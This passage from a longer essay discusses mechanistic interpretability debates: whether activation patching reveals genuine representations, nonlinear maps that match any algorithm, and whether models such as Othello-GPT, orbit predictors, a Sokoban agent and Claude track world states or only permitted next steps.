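The same problem affects a method for editing facts that makes a small change to one layer's weights so that, for example, a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In layers 20 to 35 of a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated such edits by intervening along a single direction, but the intervention had almost no effect once they removed the disconnected part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

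### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that w, the unit that really carries the signal, would also fail the test of removing the disconnected part.

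The argument is that the direction of w also has a disconnected part, since raising w by 2 and lowering v by 1 leaves 2v + w unchanged. Removing this part from the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching w raises the output to 5, while patching with this shorter vector raises it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full increase.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we scale it back to length 1, the patch has its full effect. But scaling doesn't fix the test, because the connected part of the direction (1, 1) also has the full effect at length 1. Without scaling, that part keeps 40% of the effect, more than w keeps. In a network with a single output, the connected parts of all directions lie along one line, so the test can't identify the route that the network uses. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the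 block has 768 outputs and the direction in the residual stream passed a similar test.

Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that we have no reason to expect a genuine representation to avoid directions that later layers ignore, because the activations that real inputs produce usually vary along some of those directions. They think the directions that Makelov and colleagues found show how networks distribute information. For instance, a network that computes x − x + x could contain more than one route for copying its input.

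Makelov and colleagues had considered a version of this idea, in which the block contains two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and a patch along one direction separates them. They think this is unlikely because every such block between two communicating parts of a model would probably have to contain a canceling pair, and because effective directions exist even with random weights. They admit that they have no definition of a correct explanation. They also note that rotating the three hidden units in their small network would give the direction (1, 1) the role that w has now. Their argument is therefore stronger for GPT-2, where we have independent evidence about what the components do.

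The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost about half of its preference for that name but still gives the same answer. Wu and colleagues count changed answers, so they treat the block's result of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a model may spread a signal over several components, and that three drops the size of the one above would together change the answer.

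Yet the two groups largely agree about what GPT-2 does. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% for the residual stream after layer 8 and only 4% for the block. They too conclude that the block carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching mainly in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a given position has to pass through it.

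In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that control factual answers by fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues seem right to object that such a direction only has to match an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and that it may not work for any other fact.

### Maps that match any network to any algorithm

Rotating the activations is a linear operation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the definition excludes almost nothing if researchers may redescribe the activations with any reversible map. Every algorithm then matches every network, provided that five assumptions hold:

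- We could list all possible inputs one by one, as we can with texts of finite length.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task, so that its answers agree with the algorithm's.

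Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for current networks, at least as approximations. Together, the assumptions suggest why the theorem is true. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can convert them into the result of each step of the algorithm. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead the later layers to the answer the algorithm requires.

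A small circuit described by Geiger and colleagues shows the problem. It computes the answer to the shape task from all four shapes and stores it in unit D2, which determines the output. Another unit, D1, is 1 if the first pair matches, but like h2 in the junction network, it has no effect on anything, so patching it doesn't change the output.

But we can also describe the same two units by D1 and a new variable E, which is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. This description is reversible, since D1 and E together determine D2. In normal operation, E is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. Suppose both pairs match, so D1, D2 and E are all 1. If we set D1 to 0 and keep E at 1, we have to set D2 to 0. The answer becomes "no", as the algorithm requires, and every other swap also gives the required answer. But the map now compares the two pairs, which the circuit never does as a separate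 step.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can find maps like this. In networks trained for the shape task, the accuracy of swaps fell substantially in the third layer when they used linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer when they used nonlinear ones. The most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

They then tested Pythia language models on the task with two names, using an algorithm whose only intermediate step records the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. A linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. These experiments go further than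 the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For an algorithm that copies one shape and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. But Sutter and colleagues scored all their maps on held-out examples, so testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough to rule out a spurious match.

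The argument for allowing only linear maps is the same as for linear probes, because a simpler map can do less of the computation itself. No linear map can calculate whether D1 and D2 are equal, so the restriction rules out the trick with E. In the Pythia experiment, the success of the linear map also roughly followed what the model had learned. But the patch along (1, 1) was linear too, so the restriction doesn't prevent a patch from working through an unused route.

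A researcher who allows only linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that clearly don't, although in 2025 they knew of no nonlinearly stored causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers can at least choose the permitted maps before the experiment and repeat the experiment on an untrained network. If the permitted maps also work there, their success is little evidence of what the trained network learned.

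### Patches outside the normal range

A patch can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. In the network with units u, v and w, patching along (1, 1) sets v to 1, although v is 0 for every input. Later layers may then respond in ways that reveal little about how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues observed something similar in GPT-2. Before the patch, the output of the block in layer 8 depended only weakly on the order of the names, at least in the direction that most affects the name-copying heads. After the patch, it depended strongly on the order, and in the opposite way.

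Geiger et al. and Sutter et al. both limit their definitions to patches that give each replaced part a value it would have on some real input, or after another patch of the same kind.

This limit is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the parts as the researcher has described them. In the example with u and v, the component along (1, 1) takes a value that occurs with the source, but combining it with the rest of the base state gives v an abnormal value. Sutter and colleagues prove that, even within this limit, any algorithm can be matched to any network that meets their theorem's assumptions.

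An unusual combination of activations can also be harmless. Patching w leaves u at −1 and w at 1, which no input produces, but nothing later depends on u. Such a combination does matter in the network that computes p and q. If we copy only q from the source in the earlier example, p and q are both 1. If we had defined "the first pair matches" as "p equals q", which is correct for every input, this patched state would count as a match, but the network would still respond as it does to a pair that differs. The definition fails only for a state that no input produces, which is a good reason to say in advance which states it covers.

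Patching can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the resulting state is normal. After the swap in the circuit with the idle unit, D1 and D2 are both 0. This also happens whenever the first pair differs and the second matches, so checking for abnormal activity wouldn't reveal a problem.

Researchers sometimes deliberately create a new state to find out how later layers generalize, as when Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT impossible boards. Such experiments are easier to interpret if researchers look at more than the final output. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where and when an intervention's effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

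### The same patch on different accounts of content

A successful patch shows that a state can control the output in the predicted way. To show that it normally does, a researcher needs evidence that the state varies with the feature on ordinary inputs and that later layers respond to the part that varies. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream meets both conditions fairly well.

A patch alone doesn't show which of several correlated properties a state represents, but carefully chosen inputs can narrow this down. In the junction network, copying h1 between two scenes with the same light but different weather would not change the output, while copying it between two rainy scenes with different lights would. Both results would be evidence that h1 represents the light rather than rain. Patching still can't separate properties that always occur together.

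In GPT-2, the signal about the names could mean "the repeated name came first", which describes the sentence, or "don't attend to the first name", which is close to the signal's original description. A patch that reverses the order of the names changes both at once.

Functionalists would consider how the later heads use the signal. These heads copy the right name only if the signal fits the sentence. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore represents where the repeated name is. It may also direct attention, which would make it a "pushmi-pullyu" representation. Geiger and colleagues similarly propose that a part of a network inherits the content of a step in an algorithm if it plays that step's causal role, provided that the inputs and outputs already have content. The part that matches B1 would then represent that the first two shapes are the same.

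They also point out that this makes it harder to say when a state is wrong. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for comparing shapes, except that it treats one pair of different shapes as matching. We could say that it misrepresents this pair. But an algorithm that includes the exception as a rule fits the network perfectly, and by that description the network makes no mistake. Patching favors the algorithm with the exception, whose predictions are correct for every swap. To say that the network made a mistake, we need another reason to prefer the simpler algorithm, for instance that simpler algorithms tend to predict better, or that a larger system treats the network's answer as an error.

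A moderate enactivist could accept the patching result in GPT-2 and say that the state only prepares a response, a shift of attention. To test this, one could patch the same direction while the model answers a different question, such as which name occurs twice. If the patch also changed that answer to the other name, the state's content would be harder to define by a single response. Radical enactivists would still see only another causal connection within the network.

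## Do sequence models track the state of the world or only the permitted next steps?

Two Othello boards can differ in several discs and still permit the same moves. If Othello-GPT does not distinguish such boards, a moderate enactivist is right to suspect that it tracks the permitted moves rather than the board.

We can make this suspicion precise by grouping together all states of the world that permit the same next outputs, a grouping called the next-token partition. A network that tracked only which group a board belongs to could output every legal move but couldn't distinguish two boards in the same group. The best evidence that networks tend to track these groups rather than individual states comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which studied how networks generalize when trained further on new tasks.

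### Retraining a network on arbitrary tasks

A few examples always fit many different rules, and a learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to adopt some of these rules rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned the state of the world should tend to adopt rules that depend on that state. They call their test an inductive bias probe, although it trains no decoder on the activations. For Othello, it works as follows:

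1. The researchers invent a task by assigning 0 or 1 at random to each board. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board therefore always have the same answer.
2. They train the network further on 100 examples of this task.
3. They record its answers for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 random tasks, starting from the original network each time, and compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

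The examples don't determine the right answer for a new board, so the test measures agreement rather than accuracy. Let φ(x) be the state that a sequence x leads to, and let m(x) be the retrained network's answer. The two scores are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB measures whether the network treats equal states alike, and D-IB measures whether it treats different states differently. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither score is enough alone. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

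Random Othello games rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A network could therefore appear to recognize identical boards by checking only which moves occurred. To rule this out, the experiment used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves in different orders.

They also tested a much simpler world, a line of five positions. A marker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. It can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5. The networks learned to predict the next step from long random sequences of permitted steps.

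The table shows some of the results. RNNs and LSTMs are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward only a fixed-size internal state. The "untrained" networks started with random weights before learning the small tasks.

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| RNN, trained to predict sequences | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
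| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained transformer's top prediction in Othello was legal 99.9% of the time, yet training didn't make it more likely to treat identical boards alike. Training also made it more likely to treat different boards alike. On the line, scores were high with only two or three positions and fell as the number of positions grew.

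The scores depend on the amount of retraining data. In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.86 and 0.36 with 10 examples per task, and 0.58 and 0.85 with 500. The scores therefore describe how a network generalizes from a certain amount of data, not a fixed property of the network.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to compute three natural functions of the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. The transformer answered this question correctly 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it hadn't. Learning to predict moves first improved every network on all three tasks, which would be surprising if it taught them nothing about the board beyond the legal moves.

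The researchers report that networks with better bias scores did better on these tasks. They summarize the scores by the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. But calculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same values with a minus sign, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. The untrained RNN's extreme ratio strongly influences the correlations, so they are weak evidence either way.

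### Planets without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted held-out orbits with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine how an orbit continues. But when the researchers retrained the network on small tasks defined on this state, its outputs were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

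They then retrained it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system. The predictions were poor. After retraining the network on thousands of simulated systems, they searched for a formula to fit its predicted forces. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and three of the five left out the distance between the planet and the sun. When they ran the same search on forces predicted by a simple model given the true state, it recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

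This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't make a network generalize as Newton's theory would. It isn't direct evidence for an action-oriented reading, because the network might track the world in terms other than Newton's.

### Boards that permit the same moves

Vafa and colleagues tested the action-oriented reading more directly by splitting D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different states that permit the same next steps and one for pairs that permit different next steps. If a network generalizes according to which next steps are permitted, it should confuse the states in the first kind of pair more often, so the first score should be lower.

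| Network, trained to predict sequences | Line: same steps permitted | Line: different steps permitted | Othello: same moves permitted | Othello: different moves permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The difference is in the predicted direction in every network, including two others with a newer design. The researchers also retrained networks to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues write that the networks recover "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

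The scores suggest that networks tend to track the permitted moves, but not that they track only those moves. A network that used only the partition would always give the same answer for two boards in the same group, so it would score 0 on such pairs. The transformer scored 0.46 in Othello and 0.63 on the line.

The difference could also arise because states that permit the same steps may be more similar in other ways. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 permit the same steps, and they are also close together. If all pairs are equally common, two different positions in this group are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for positions from different groups. A network that encoded the position as a single number, and gave similar outputs for similar numbers, would produce the same pattern without using information about which steps are permitted. Othello boards that permit the same moves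 probably also have more discs in common than other pairs do. To exclude this explanation, a researcher would have to compare pairs that are equally similar in other respects.

### Five positions on a line

The line also shows why the next-token partition is often not enough for prediction. The partition has three groups: position 1, positions 2 to 4, and position 5. The table shows what happens one step later.

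| Position | Permitted now | Permitted after a step left | Permitted after a step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay, right | (can't step left) | Left, stay, right |
| 2 | Left, stay, right | Stay, right | Left, stay, right |
| 3 | Left, stay, right | Left, stay, right | Left, stay, right |
| 4 | Left, stay, right | Left, stay, right | Left, stay |
| 5 | Left, stay | Left, stay, right | (can't step right) |

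A system that carries forward only its current state must distinguish all five positions to keep predicting the permitted steps correctly, although it never has to output a position. Suppose it carried forward only the current group, and the marker stepped left from somewhere in the middle group. If the marker was at 2, it is now at 1 and can't move left again, but if it was at 3, it is now at 2 and can. The system can't predict whether another step left is permitted, because it discarded the difference between 2 and 3 when that difference had no effect on the permitted steps. A step right separates 4 from 2 and 3 in the same way.

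This applies to the recurrent networks, which have no other access to earlier steps. If they assign the right probability to every next step, they must distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4. Their top prediction was always permitted, but that doesn't prove they do, since "stay" is permitted everywhere. Yet the table of split scores shows that they have the bias toward the partition. A network can therefore have this bias even if it tracks the exact position.

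The argument doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because a transformer can reread the whole sequence at every step. It can recompute the position by starting at 1, adding the number of steps right and subtracting the number of steps left. The position may then appear in its activations as an intermediate result, but the transformer doesn't need to preserve it from one step to the next.

The number of past positions a transformer is given also seems to affect what it computes. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simpler simulated orbits. With exact coordinates and a small time interval, the current and previous positions are enough to calculate the next position from the force. When the network was given only these two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given 100 positions, the force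 R² fell to about 0.9, but probes recovered the size and orientation of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues infer that the second network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler would have done. The second network also made more accurate long-range predictions.

Liu and colleagues also changed the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so their network had to learn which symbols stood for neighboring places. It learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 for a linear readout of the coordinates. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training. Their evidence consists of probe scores without interventions, but it suggests that a network can represent the shape of an orbit, and not only the next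 step, without representing Newton's forces.

### Different beliefs, same prediction

Researchers can test more directly whether transformers keep distinctions that have no effect on the next prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by processes with hidden states. Someone who sees only the output can't always know the hidden state, but can assign a probability to each possibility. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. If η is the current belief and the next symbol is x, the new belief is

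η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps forever: it outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point and sees 0 followed by 1. These must be the two fixed digits, so the next digit is random and has a 50% chance of being 1. Another observer sees 1 followed by 0. The next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so the chance of a 1 is again 50%. If both observers then see a 1, the first knows that the following digit is 0, while the second knows only that it is random. Their beliefs about where the process was in its cycle must therefore have differed before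 they saw the 1, even though they had made the same prediction for that digit.

To test whether transformers make such distinctions, Shai and colleagues trained one on a process that repeatedly outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer can have 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to these beliefs. Distances between the beliefs recovered by the map closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that give the same next-bit prediction.

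However, the map worked only when it combined the activations of all the layers. The last layer lacked many of the distinctions, as we might expect if it only outputs the next prediction. No single component of the network can read every layer at once, as the linear map does. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs. The fit did improve as the network's predictions improved during training, so the fit isn't just a result of having many activations to choose from.

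According to the theory behind the experiment, training on the next symbol can teach a network about later ones because a distinction that doesn't matter now may matter after further input, so discarding it would make later predictions worse. For recurrent networks, earlier mathematical work implies that the best possible prediction requires keeping everything about the past that bears on any part of the future. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that this is much less obvious for transformers, for the reason we saw on the line. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the task with three digits perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear encoding that training produced.

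Their processes had at most five hidden states, and later work uses more realistic data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on text that depends on a hidden variable with eight states. A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs from the model's activations. But the R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a comparison model whose training text included the eight states just as often, but which hadn't learned how one leads to the next. Much of the probe's success therefore came from recognizing the current state from recent words. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses the same concern by comparing language models with predictors that use only the last few symbols.

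In Othello, the board determines which moves can follow, now and later, so Shai and colleagues' theory suggests that a good predictor of moves should track the board, though it needn't track all of it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) restates the theory in terms of what each context predicts about the entire future. Suppose that the row, the column and both diagonals through a disc are full. No later move can flip that disc or use it to trap others, so two boards that differ only in its color permit the same moves for the rest of the game. A perfect predictor of moves needn't encode the color, even though it affects the score. The theory therefore supports a partition finer than the next-token partition but coarser than the complete state of the board.

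### How a network can contain the board but not generalize by it

Linear probes can read "mine" and "theirs" from Othello-GPT's activations almost perfectly. This is compatible with the network having only a weak bias toward using the board state when it learns something new. Probes test what a fixed network's activations contain, while Vafa and colleagues test which rules the network learns from new training.

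A small example shows how the results can differ. Suppose a network's activations consist of two numbers, s and k. s is 1 or −1 depending on the board, and k is 3 or −3 depending on the order of the moves that led there. A linear probe trained to predict the board from examples of all four combinations learns weights of 1 for s and 0 for k and is always right.

Now suppose that we train a new output on two examples, with the answer 1 for activations (1, 3) and −1 for (−1, −3). Many weights fit both examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the smallest ones if it starts from zero and adjusts only the output weights:

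0.1s + 0.3k.

For a new sequence with activations (1, −3), the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. This sequence leads to the same board as the first example but gets the opposite answer, because k is larger than s and the examples didn't show that k was irrelevant. The activations contain complete information about the board, but the retrained network's answer depends on the order of the moves.

Retraining all the weights can also change the activations. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared full retraining with a linear probe on the unchanged network, using 50 sets of solar systems outside the range of the training data. The probe predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After full retraining, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.05.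 In the later layers, the activations hardly resembled the original ones, and individual units had become less closely correlated with speed and distance. All the stars in the retraining data had the same mass, which may have led the network to learn a rule that fails elsewhere.

Internò and colleagues conclude that retraining had overwritten knowledge of physics that the network already contained. Their results do show that a poor score after retraining doesn't prove that the information was missing. But full retraining can also produce a much higher score when linear probes find almost no information in the original network, so a good score doesn't prove that the information was already there. In simulations of a supernova, the correlation for energy was about 0.2 at best with linear probes on the original networks and 0.71 after full retraining.

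But this doesn't refute Vafa and colleagues. If a little retraining is enough to erase the force, the network has no strong tendency to build on it, as they claimed. The probe's predictions were also off by about 25% on average, and its success doesn't show that the original network used the force to predict orbits.

Vafa and colleagues' method has an advantage over decoding when several descriptions of the state are decodable, because it depends only on whether two states are equal. It doesn't matter whether the researcher calls a disc "black" or "mine". But the method replaces the mechanism we want to understand with a retrained one. To find out what the board does in the original Othello-GPT, we still need interventions such as the editing experiments.

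### A bag of heuristics

Even if a network computes the board, it might do so without anything like the rules of Othello. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, conjecture that Othello-GPT uses many separate rules of thumb, each about a small part of the board. For example, one unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. In many games, the decoded state of a square changes back and forth from layer to layer, as we would expect if the network were adding up unreliable clues.

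The model seems to get from the board to the legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. Lin and colleagues found units in layers 4 to 6 that together detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, with each unit specific to one move. Other units respond mainly to how far along the game is, which helps because corner moves are rarely legal early on.

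Silencing the pattern units in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Singh and colleagues later replaced units with the small decision trees that approximate them, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same units reduced its accuracy sharply. So simple rules capture much of what these units do, though not everything in the network. Singh and colleagues also mention work by Maar that found disc-flipping mechanisms that don't follow local rules.

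The heuristics account mainly concerns how the network computes the board, not whether it does, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against a world model. The rule about A4 changes the encoded state of three squares, and it makes sense only as part of a process that tracks discs. The pattern-detecting units fit an action-oriented description much better, because each one prepares a particular move. Othello-GPT seems to contain both kinds of state, with the board more prominent in earlier layers and the legal moves in later ones.

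Lin and colleagues present their conclusion as a best guess and can't rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm. Readers who commented on their report questioned whether the two explanations exclude each other. A circuit that adds numbers in parallel also consists of many small local operations, yet it carries out an algorithm. A transformer also can't take its finished board from the previous move and apply the latest move to it. If it completes each board in layer 6, for example, the finished previous board is available only to later layers, when the current board should already be finished. A game can require up to 60 updates in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. Partial results and rules of thumb may be close to the best that this design allows.

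### When games break the rules

A network that tracks the board should continue the same way after any two openings that lead to the same position. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and others in which a network trained on championship games failed this test. It predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games didn't have these problems. This test requires no retraining, so it provides better evidence about the original network than the bias scores do. The results also suggest that whether a network tracks the state depends on its training data, since a network can predict championship games fairly well by relying on familiar sequences.

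Cao and colleagues studied the network trained on random games and distinguished three ways to break the rules: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping a disc, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. The network assigned little total probability to illegal moves, though the total rose to about 7% near the end of the game. Linear probes on its activations could separate legal moves from illegal ones and the three kinds of violation from one another.

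The third violation is the most relevant here because recognizing it requires information about the opponent's legal moves on the same board, which a list of the current player's legal moves doesn't contain. The result therefore suggests that the activations contain more than the next-token partition. To show that the network computed this information, we would also need to know how well a probe could do with simple facts about the moves.

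Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without labeled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one turn to the next. Their detector looks for unusually short steps after the suspicious move. It scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%, and 75% of the time when applied to the components found by a sparse autoencoder. They make no claim about causes. An illegal move also creates a sequence unlike anything in the training data, so the change in step length might be a response to unfamiliar input rather than to a broken rule.

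## Where action-oriented readings of networks fail, and where they hold

The list of moves determines the Othello board, so a network can always recompute the board from its input. The enactivist case is strongest in tasks like this, where a system can consult its surroundings again instead of storing a description of them. In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio pointed out that some problems don't allow this. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerns things that are absent, merely possible or so abstract that they have no physical sign in common. For example, someone planning a route around next week's roadworks can't look at them yet, and someone picking out the stolen items in a room can't go by shape or color, because stolen things needn't look alike.

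The criterion applies to problems, and a system might solve such a problem through luck or a shortcut. To apply it to networks, we can look for three things inside them:

- Planning: a state about a later step forms before the network takes that step, and affects what it does in the meantime.
- Reuse: one state contributes to many tasks that require different outputs.
- Separation: a state's content differs from what the network is currently outputting.

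Each of these makes it harder to read a network's states as action-oriented, meaning that they describe a situation only in terms of what to do in it. Planning is the weakest of the three as evidence against that reading, because plans consist of actions.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. It can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given an explicit model of it. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times before each move.

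The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both depend on future moves, so the researchers could label the examples only after each game had ended. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the raw board.

That baseline is easy to beat, however, because a probe given only one square of the raw board, or a patch of nine, has no information about boxes and targets elsewhere on the board. Any competent agent has to combine information from the whole board, so it isn't surprising that its activations predict its moves better.

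Better evidence comes from games in which the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps. The board didn't change, but the moves that probes decoded became more accurate over the 15 extra updates, so the improvement must have come from processing inside the agent. In some examples, the decoded route grew forward from a box or backward from a target, and in others the agent dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked. Probes decoded routes for the boxes even in a few levels with no agent to push them.

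Bush and colleagues then edited the plans by adding a probe's direction to the activations for particular squares. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the direction for "never" along the short route and the direction for the first step of the longer route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
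|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path, probe's directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Path of a box, probe's directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Path of a box, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The decoded states influence where the agent goes. But the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the edit may have worked partly by making the agent avoid one square at a time. In the examples they show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to follow the longer route, which suggests the agent replanned.

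### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often finds possible rhymes before it starts the second line of a rhyming couplet. Language models output one word or part of a word at a time, so it could have improvised until the last word and then looked for a rhyme. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". States for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began.

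When the researchers suppressed the state for "rabbit", the model changed the earlier words of the line to lead up to "habit". They also inserted a state for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The same kind of edit had no effect at other positions. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

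These states concern a word that the model will output several steps later, and they affect the words in between. A network that tracked only which words may come next would not need them. But they still concern the network's own future output.

### What it takes to pursue many goals

Brooks proposed that a robot can use the world as its own model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this has a limit. Their theorem concerns agents that choose actions to achieve a given goal. If such an agent succeeds often enough at a sufficient range of multi-step goals, anyone who can query its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

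As a simplified example, suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3, and we want to learn this number from a robot's choices. The robot can turn left or right before pushing the door 100 times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot picks the likelier option, so it turns left if k is 30 or more and right if k is 29 or less. By varying k and seeing where its choice switches, we can estimate the probability as 0.3 without watching the robot push the door.

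Real agents make mistakes, which blur the switching point. Let δ be the largest shortfall in the agent's chance of achieving a goal, as a share of the best possible chance, and let n be the largest number of steps in its goals. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.065. For an agent that achieves goals half as often as a perfect one, the limit is 0.092. With n = 10,001, it falls below 0.01 for both agents. So an agent that can pursue very long goals must have learned a great deal about its environment, even if it often fails.

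The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change. The agent must also see the complete state and choose without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't meet the last two conditions, though the model recovered from an agent that chooses randomly is less accurate.

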